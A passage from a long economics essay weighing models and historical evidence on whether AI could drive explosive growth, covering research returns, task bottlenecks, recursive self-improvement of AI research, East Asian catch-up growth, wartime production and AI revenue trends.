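Erdil and Besiroglu also do not need α to equal 1, because research adds to the loop. With research returns of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as the accumulable inputs have a combined weight above 0.68. Inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land, could therefore account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration. Theories of steady growth depend more on exact values, because they need the returns and the weight to add up to exactly 1, while acceleration only needs the sum to be above 1.

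Hammond's better argument is that the 0.32 figure might not last. He expects research returns to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and doubts that a figure measured in today's economy would apply in a very different one. Nobody can test this yet, because labour has not been accumulable in rich countries since the late 19th century.

He also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not produce increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits in better ovens can keep growing until its customers switch to hamburgers, which better pizza ovens do not improve. This is a good reason not to generalise from a single company. But the 0.32 describes productivity across the whole American economy, so it already reflects such switching.

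### If ideas keep getting harder to find

FAI's essay draws on Philippon's finding that productivity growth is additive, meaning that productivity rises by a similar amount each year rather than by a similar percentage. Hammond expects AI to increase that amount. Growth would then speed up, perhaps dramatically, before slowing again, and he struggles to imagine it staying at 30 percent.

But additive productivity growth would not prevent acceleration if machines had replaced labour entirely. In the AK model, the growth rate is s × A, the share of output invested times productivity, so if A rises by a fixed amount each year, the growth rate also rises by a fixed amount. If a quarter of output is invested and A starts at 0.4 and gains 0.01 a year, growth rises from 10 to 12.5 percent in ten years. Hammond's forecast therefore depends less on the pattern of productivity growth than on his doubt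 that adding machines and AI workers could keep raising output in proportion.

Falling research returns matter more to the version of the argument in which growth comes mainly from new ideas. Davidson replies that his models already include them, and that AI systems would increase research effort so much faster than a human population can grow that they would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If returns proved far worse than the American data imply, growth could still be rapid while investors built up the stock of AI workers, but it might not keep accelerating.

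### Infinite output and physical limits

Many of these models, like Roodman's, predict infinite output on a definite date. Davidson argues that a model can be useful over a limited range even if it fails beyond it. Some of the models never reach infinity. The AK model with A fixed, for example, grows at a constant rate. But those that do reach infinity may, like Roodman's, fail before growth gets to 30 percent.

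Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much output could grow before energy or land ran out. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy and land use rose in proportion to output, with no gains in efficiency, land would run out first, after a 67-fold expansion.

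At 30 percent a year, the economy would grow that much in 16 years. So physical limits allow explosive growth, but possibly only for a short period. Better technology would extend that period, but shortages of particular materials or limits on how fast companies can build power stations could end it much earlier.

Erdil and Besiroglu also made a crude estimate from the historical record. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era, and one important new bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. By their rule of thumb, this implies a 40 percent chance that a new one will appear before growth rises another tenfold. That figure is little more than a guess, because it rests on a single past bottleneck. They then lowered it to between 10 and 33 percent, because machines and workers together seem to have a weight well above 0.68.

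Hammond adds that someone has to want all this output. He gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can drive, and notes that a rich person's day still has only 24 hours. Davidson thinks people could adjust to their wealth rising 30 percent a year and would still want more. Rich people find ways to spend money, but that doesn't show that an entire population could keep doubling its consumption every few years.

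### Automating AI research alone

AI could speed up AI research long before it could run farms, hospitals and mines. It could do much of the research without robots, because that work consists of writing software and running experiments on computers. This creates a smaller feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this loop is strong enough to sustain itself. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI capabilities improve at an increasing rate even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay the same. AI progress today is not evidence of such an acceleration, because those inputs have been growing very quickly.

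Full automation of AI research would not guarantee it either. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop can still fade if the difficulty of finding good algorithms rises fast enough, or if research runs short of computing power or data. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

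They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They then followed a one-point improvement around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some percentage, x.
2. Algorithms then become x percent more efficient, meaning that developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so the calculation assumes that each percent of effort yields a percent of efficiency.
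3. Each percent of efficiency raises the score of the next model by about 0.065 points.

For the last step to return the full point, x must be about 15.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that x has been about 9, below the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

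The estimate is rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research also depends on more than engineers' time, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9 percent.

But the threshold might also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore also have been growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

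Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the work (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also argues that the loop is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop probably does not sustain itself yet, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how close it is.

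Even if AI research accelerated, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. It could therefore become superhuman at making its own software more efficient while remaining mediocre at managing a hospital. AI research would then accelerate without much change in GDP.

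The same unevenness can stop the loop within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until someone improved the other process.

The wider economy also affects AI research, because more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips and data. This already happens within AI companies. For it to happen across the whole economy, AI must raise total output substantially, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how strongly output responds to better AI. They left this wider loop out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly.

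Faster AI research would therefore affect economic growth mainly through its effect on other work. It could make AI workers cheaper, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, making them ten times cheaper multiplies growth by five. But that formula assumes that AI can do every job, including the physical ones, which require robots as well as better algorithms for training AI.

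## How tasks that AI cannot do limit growth

If AI could do nine-tenths of the work in an economy, total output would still depend heavily on how much of the remaining tenth people got done. Computers already give some idea of this limit. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that people today have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

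Jones calls such tasks weak links, and other economists call them bottlenecks. The idea draws heavily on a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Good engines could not make up for the failed seal.

### Cheap things take a smaller share of spending

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that factory workers kept producing more per hour, while a string quartet still needed four players and as much time as ever. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is the Baumol effect. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of people's spending, and total growth slows towards their rate.

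The strength of the effect depends on how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people increase their use of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in relative price raises relative use by only about 5 percent, so people spend a smaller share of their money on the cheaper thing. With an elasticity of 1 the share stays the same, and above 1 it rises. Economists call two things complements when the elasticity between them is below 1.

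Suppose people spend half their money on goods, where productivity grows by 10 percent a year, and half on services, where it grows by 1 percent. Total productivity grows by 5.5 percent a year at first. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, goods make up only about a quarter of spending after 25 years, and growth has fallen to 3.3 percent. After 50 years they make up about a tenth, and growth is just under 2 percent, even though productivity in goods is still growing by 10 percent a year.

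Something like this has happened to computers. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to the owners of computer equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that it has since fallen to 3 percent. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

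### A limit on the level of output

Economists often describe an economy of many tasks with one formula:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ)

Output stays limited even if AI provides unlimited amounts of most tasks. Suppose every task starts at 1, so total output is also 1. If AI then provides unlimited amounts of half the tasks, 1/Yᵢ drops to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/Yᵢ across all tasks falls to one half, and output doubles. If AI does the same for 90 percent of tasks, the average falls to one tenth and output rises tenfold.

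This calculation assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do no other work. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The next table shows the same calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay put | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay put | 90% free, workers move |
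|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A doubling spread over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and a tenfold rise adds about 11.5 (both continuously compounded). If the workers move, the figures are 6.9 and 23 points. If the gains were spread over a century instead, each figure would be a fifth as large. Once AI has taken over all the tasks it can, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

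Tasks that AI cannot do limit how high output can go, but they do not determine how fast it gets there. Someone who expects these tasks to keep growth near 2 percent also has to believe that AI will take over few tasks or will do so slowly.

### How automation can leave growth steady

Machines have been taking over tasks for more than a century without raising the growth rate much. A 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones shows how this can happen. The economist Matt Clancy outlined the model in his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk.

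Suppose inventors have to complete many tasks to sustain 2 percent growth and can't skip any. Because ideas get harder to find, each task takes 1 percent more hours every year. Machines also take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the ones still done by humans, which gives each about 1 percent more workers. The extra workers make up for the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2 percent. After a century, machines do nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and growth has not changed.

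Growth can take off in this model if automation becomes much faster or if machines take over every task, which restores the feedback between output and ideas. Clancy thinks the history of docks, assembly lines and office calculation supports the model. Machines replaced people in all three, the displaced workers moved to other jobs, and growth stayed steady.

Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely requires faster or complete automation, but he expects AI to bring it. Earlier machines took over small parts of production, and firms had to redesign a lot of the surrounding work to use them. AI able to do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once. Investors can also add computing power much faster than a country can train engineers. His reply is good if AI becomes that general, but the comparison with earlier automation still holds if AI remains a collection of specialised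 tools.

### Jones and Tonetti's projection

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly tasks have been automated. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks needed in each of several industries and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. For American private business as a whole, the share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

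They estimated from these figures and official data that machines had improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They then calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. This suggests that better machines raised growth mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks.

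Relying on ChatGPT is an obvious weakness, and Jones and Tonetti call this part of their work heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because the estimates include firms' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise. They put the cognitive work that people now do at a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free output of all that work would raise GDP by only about 18 percent.

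That number applies if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.8, enough to double the growth rate over that period.

In their projections, automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

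| | AI continues the past | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Already infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

For each speed of automation, they also vary how many tasks are eventually automated. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, which is their guess at how fast people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. At the slower speed, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so even someone who knew that AI would eventually do everything could not conclude that growth would rise soon.

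Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, depends on a very small difference. By their approximate formula, it does so if

(0.5 + x/0.7) / 3 > 1

where x is the percentage of human tasks that machines take over each year at the start. The threshold is 1.75, and their estimate is 1.7. ChatGPT's answers cannot possibly be that precise. In fact, the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper put the economy above the threshold, and the March version puts it just below. The difference hardly affects the next few decades, but it makes their very long-run forecasts close to worthless.

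The faster case is also sensitive to revisions. In slides for a talk in May, Jones put growth in 2040 at 13 percent instead of nearly 10. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice its actual rate, so its dates are probably too early if the rest is right. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) calls even this case too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier.

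In the January version, faster automation raised output by only 4 percent by 2040. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement.

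The point about directing research is weaker than it looks. Clancy had already noted that companies have always had an incentive to aim research at bottlenecks, and that growth has not sped up even though they spend far more on research than they used to. The historical data that Jones and Tonetti use therefore already include the effects of such research. Coey's argument works only if AI makes this research more successful than it has been.

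He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would rise with investment. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker is much like a better machine. The main effect of adding them would be that machines become good enough at more tasks sooner.

Coey is more persuasive when he questions using decades of data to describe a technology that has changed so much in recent years. If AI helps scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, the old relation between research effort and new ideas may no longer hold. Jones and Tonetti's faster case partly answers this objection, but they base its speed on the computer industry, not on evidence about AI. Coey does not offer a rival model, and admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building them.

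### Acemoglu's estimate for ten years

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who calculated in 2024 how much AI would raise American TFP over ten years. Cunningham's survey of growth forecasts lists the inputs Acemoglu used.

1. AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the economy.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
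3. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent, and 27 percent of 4.6 percent is about 1.2 percent.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of production. With a share of about 57 percent, the total saving is 0.71 percent.

This is at most 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year total to less than 0.53 percent to allow for tasks that would be harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments.

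Bottlenecks play almost no part in this result. The gain from any small improvement is roughly the share of costs multiplied by the saving, whatever the elasticity. The total is tiny because Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect less than a twentieth of the economy's tasks. If AI did all of those tasks for free, the elasticity were 0.5 and workers did not move to other tasks, output would still rise by only about 5 percent.

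The 20 percent figure is out of date, because it comes from a 2023 study of what the language models of the time could help with. Jones's slides describe a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, that did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of American GDP. It also estimated labour cost savings of about 25 percent, rising to 40 percent over the coming decades. Acemoglu's 27 percent is therefore reasonable for early tools but probably too low for a whole decade.

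The 23 percent figure was doubtful from the start because it comes from a study of computer vision (AI that analyses images), not of language models. But Penn Wharton still uses it, and slow adoption could keep the true figure low even as AI improves.

Replacing these inputs raises the estimate considerably, but it is still not large. If AI can help with 40 percent of tasks, firms automate half of those, and labour costs fall by 40 percent, TFP rises by about 4.6 percent over ten years. If firms automate all of those tasks, TFP rises by about 9 percent, or slightly less than 1 percent a year.

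Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used similar arithmetic in 2023 and reached a much higher figure. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. They then added a percentage point a year for faster innovation, which a calculation about existing tasks leaves out. Neither calculation would apply to transformative AI, because it would do most tasks and probably create new ones.

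### How other models reach 12 or 18 percent

In 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled AI that can eventually do every task. They ranked tasks by the computation each requires and assumed that AI can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. They also assumed that tasks are complements, so bottlenecks slow growth in their model, as in Jones and Tonetti's.

In one of the scenarios, tasks have no maximum difficulty and people always have some left to do. In the others, there is a hardest task, and AI eventually learns to do it. If that takes 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, because machines can then do every task and workers are no longer scarce. The 18 percent figure therefore depends on assuming that AI can eventually do every task, and that it will do so within 20 years.

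GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, predicts fast growth with far less automation. According to Cunningham, world output in the model grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. That 40 percent includes only tasks that AI takes over from now on. The prediction doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines already do most tasks while growth is 2 percent, because they count everything machines have taken over since people did the work by hand.

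A rough calculation shows that 12 percent growth is not absurd. If AI made 40 percent of today's tasks free, and workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 2.8-fold, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. Spread over ten years, that increase would add about 10 points a year to the growth the economy would otherwise have had. At the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, machines would need about 30 years to take over 40 percent of the tasks that people still do, and the same increase would add only about 3.4 points a year.

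GATE projects rapid growth partly because it assumes that society invests the amount that would benefit people most over their lifetimes. For 2025, that meant investing about $25 trillion in AI, far more than was actually spent. Its results also vary widely with its settings, since another quoted result has growth above 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated. Under the default settings, growth reaches 30 percent by 2035. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not expect U.S. growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

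| Estimate | What AI or other machines take over | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks in ten years | At most 0.07 points a year more |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the past | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry speed | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
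| GATE | 40% of tasks, with enormous investment | 12% a year at that point |
| Korinek and Suh | Every task within 20 years | About 18% a year |

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon. Even if all these economists agreed that tasks are complements, they could still disagree by more than 15 percentage points.

### Which tasks could stay with people

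Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would become explosive once AI had automated the vast majority of human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Besiroglu thinks AI could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100 even if people still had to do a quarter of tasks. The formula above gives this range if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and the elasticity is between about 0.4 and 0.7. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold if workers could move and less than double if they could not. Retraining a lawyer as a nurse takes years, so Besiroglu's range seems optimistic for a rapid transition.

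Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Most jobs require physical work, and good robots may take longer to build than good software. A robot may also have to learn a job as slowly as a human apprentice, because the data it needs appear only as it does the work. Later copies would be delayed less, since they could start with everything the first robot had learned. Besiroglu adds that if physical work holds back everything else, its price will stay high and investors will try hardest to automate it.

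Shortages of energy and materials limit growth differently from tasks that only people can do. Besiroglu says a shortage of a resource can limit rapid growth only if the economy depends on it, nothing can replace it, and nobody can increase its supply by, say, a factor of ten. Energy meets the first two conditions but probably not the third in the long run, because sunlight supplies far more energy than people use. Slow construction of power stations could still delay a surge in growth by years without preventing it.

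Some work also takes time that extra intelligence can't easily shorten. Crops have to grow, and doctors have to wait to see whether a drug helps. Besiroglu replies that researchers could run many experiments at once, launching dozens of rockets instead of redesigning one after each failure. Better simulations might also make some experiments unnecessary. Running experiments at once would save a lot of time when they are independent, but much less when each depends on the result of the last.

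Regulation could reserve tasks for people even after AI can do them well. Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences, new drugs need approval, and builders need planning permission. Besiroglu thinks the profits from AI would give companies an enormous incentive to change or evade such rules. He also estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60 percent a year, making it about 10,000 times cheaper after ten years. He thinks this would make AI very hard to restrict, but lower training costs do not remove licensing requirements. He concedes that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear power and other technologies, and that nobody can be confident how it will affect AI.

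Better AI cannot remove a preference for human service. People still go to concerts even though they can listen to the best recordings ever made, and many prefer a teacher in the room. They may also insist on human judges and politicians. If everything else becomes cheap, people could spend most of their money on these services.

An economist who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy made this the main objection to explosive growth. The reviewer argued that people treat broad kinds of goods as complements. When refrigerators become cheap, a family spends the savings on a holiday or a course rather than on more refrigerators. The reviewer also expected richer people to seek out handmade and deliberately inefficient products, and asked how AI could improve a massage or a restaurant meal with one's wife.

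People might also use higher productivity to work less. If wages rose by 10 percent a year, someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35 and could retire. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent, but the chance of explosive growth in output at close to zero, even if AI could replace people at every task.

That last figure seems too low. Davidson pointed out that output need not fall when people retire if AI can do all the work. The reviewer accepted this in principle but doubted it would happen within the next 50 to 100 years. They also agreed that demand from poorer countries could delay the effect, and that people might never have enough of some things, such as better health.

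Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so most people lack many of the ordinary goods they want. But at 30 percent growth a year, the world average would reach today's American level in about seven years. The reviewer thought productivity might not level off until it was 100 or 1,000 times higher than today, which would take 18 or 26 years at that rate. Limits on demand could therefore end a period of explosive growth within a generation, but they give little reason to doubt that it could begin.

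## Shorter records of fast growth

The 2 percent record and the long-run record both average growth over long periods. Within those periods, some countries grew by nearly 10 percent a year for decades, and some industries doubled their output in months. People who expect AI to speed up growth cite these cases to show that economies can grow much faster than frontier economies usually do.

### Catching up in East Asia

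The Second World War destroyed about 40 percent of Japan's capital stock. According to the economics website Econlib, Japanese output grew by 9.6 percent a year from 1952 to 1971, making it nearly six times as large. Only the first part of this growth was rebuilding. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015) notes that income per person had passed its prewar level by 1956, and rapid growth continued until 1973.

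By then Japanese income per person was 69 percent of the American level, so Japan had much less left to copy. Growth had often exceeded 10 percent a year, but *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period* (Yoshioka and Kawasaki, 2016) shows that it fell to around 5 percent in the 1970s and to between 1 and 3 percent after the early 1990s. South Korea's income per person grew by 6.3 percent a year from 1962 to 1982 and by 8.4 percent from 1982 to 1991, then slowed to about 4.4 percent. China grew fast for longer, averaging 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018 according to Davidson, enough to multiply output more than thirtyfold.

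Such long runs are rare. The *Growth Report* (2008), from a commission led by the economist Michael Spence, counted only 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950. As the Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) points out, the commission studied only those 13, which range from China and Brazil to Malta and Oman. Its work therefore can't show how often countries that try to grow this fast succeed.

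Most fast growth also ends fairly soon. Up to 2010, countries had 28 spells of at least eight years in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median spell lasted nine years, though a few were still going, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent a year.

Still, whole countries in East Asia built power stations, moved people off farms and trained them for new jobs fast enough to grow by nearly 10 percent a year. These cases rule out the common objection that such changes take too long for rapid growth. Davidson adds that growth of 30 percent would be only about three times as fast as China's, but that comparison understates the gap because growth compounds. Over 25 years, output would grow about tenfold at China's rate and about 700-fold at 30 percent.

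Japan and China were also catching up, which the most advanced economy cannot do, though AI might change that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems doing research would probably produce a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years. Companies could not use all of it at once, so even the United States would have a backlog of unused inventions, much as Japan did in 1952. The East Asian record would then be a reasonable guide to how fast people can absorb new technology, and it suggests growth closer to 10 percent a year than 30.

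### Converting factories in wartime

The frontier economy has grown much faster than 2 percent a year, though only briefly. In the US government's national accounts, American GDP grew by more than 15 percent in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943. Part of this growth came from employing people and factories still idle from the Depression. Wartime price controls and rationing make the figures less reliable than usual.

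Output of individual products grew even faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared yearly growth in the output of several goods before and after a war suddenly raised demand. In their figures, 1 means no growth and 2 means output doubles in a year.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
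| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

Fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But a car factory that switches to tanks stops making cars, so total output rises by much less than arms output. Production also fell sharply once the orders stopped. Synthetic rubber, a new industry rather than a converted one, took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

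Companies can still convert or build factories quickly. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more.

These times are far shorter than the decades that factory owners took to reorganise around electric motors. Those owners had little reason to hurry, whereas a wartime government can order companies to change. AI companies would have to be motivated by profit, which might be enough if robots could do most manual work cheaply, but the wartime record is not evidence either way.

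### AI's own trends

AI is already growing much faster than any of these economies. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year.

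The figures are uncertain because companies no longer publish many of the details, so researchers have to estimate how much computing power the largest training runs used. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent range for yearly growth in computing power runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Computing power is also an input, and it can grow much faster than economic output. GPT-4 used at least 100,000 times as much effective computation as GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years earlier, while world output grew by roughly a tenth over the same period.

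METR tracks something closer to useful work, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May the best model had reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software, and few employers would accept a 50 percent success rate.

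Revenue is better evidence of economic value, because customers pay for AI only if they think it is worth the money. In November 2023, Ege Erdil guessed that the leading AI companies might have revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. In a 2025 conversation with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, Erdil said this had been too pessimistic. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but OpenAI's revenue was still roughly tripling each year.

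OpenAI has apparently kept up that pace. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) put it close to $70 billion, but relied on unnamed sources.

Spending on data centres is rising quickly too. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, that the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more than the year before. The planned total includes some investment unrelated to AI, and it is based on what the companies expect AI to earn, which could be wrong.

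### Why these trends cannot simply continue

A small sector can grow explosively for years without much effect on the economy. Suppose AI makes up 0.5 percent of GDP and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. AI adds about half a percentage point to growth in the first year and about one point in the second.

| Year | AI's share of the economy at the end of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
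|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 22% | 14% |
| 8 | 52% | 37% |

The table assumes that nothing else shrinks. If companies pay for AI by dismissing staff who then stay unemployed, slower growth in the rest of the economy offsets part of the gain.

By the eighth year, either the economy has changed completely or the sector has stopped doubling. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from $70 billion, it would exceed the present GDP of the United States, about $30 trillion, within six years. Such growth usually slows, as it did for computers, whose share of business income eventually fell.

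The trends show that AI is growing fast enough to transform the economy within a decade if it doesn't slow down, but we can't tell from them when it will slow down. Erdil expected a slowdown too early, but his reasoning was sensible because large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, and the slowdown may still come.

### Machines that make more machines

A sector can keep growing for longer if it makes its own workers. The robotics industry is a long way from doing that. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Companies make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, but these are a much older product, and their annual output takes about eight years to double.

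Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

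Even 10 million robots would replace only a small share of workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a robot can work about five times as many hours as an employee. Ten million robots would then do the work of 50 million people, less than 2 percent of the world's more than three billion workers.

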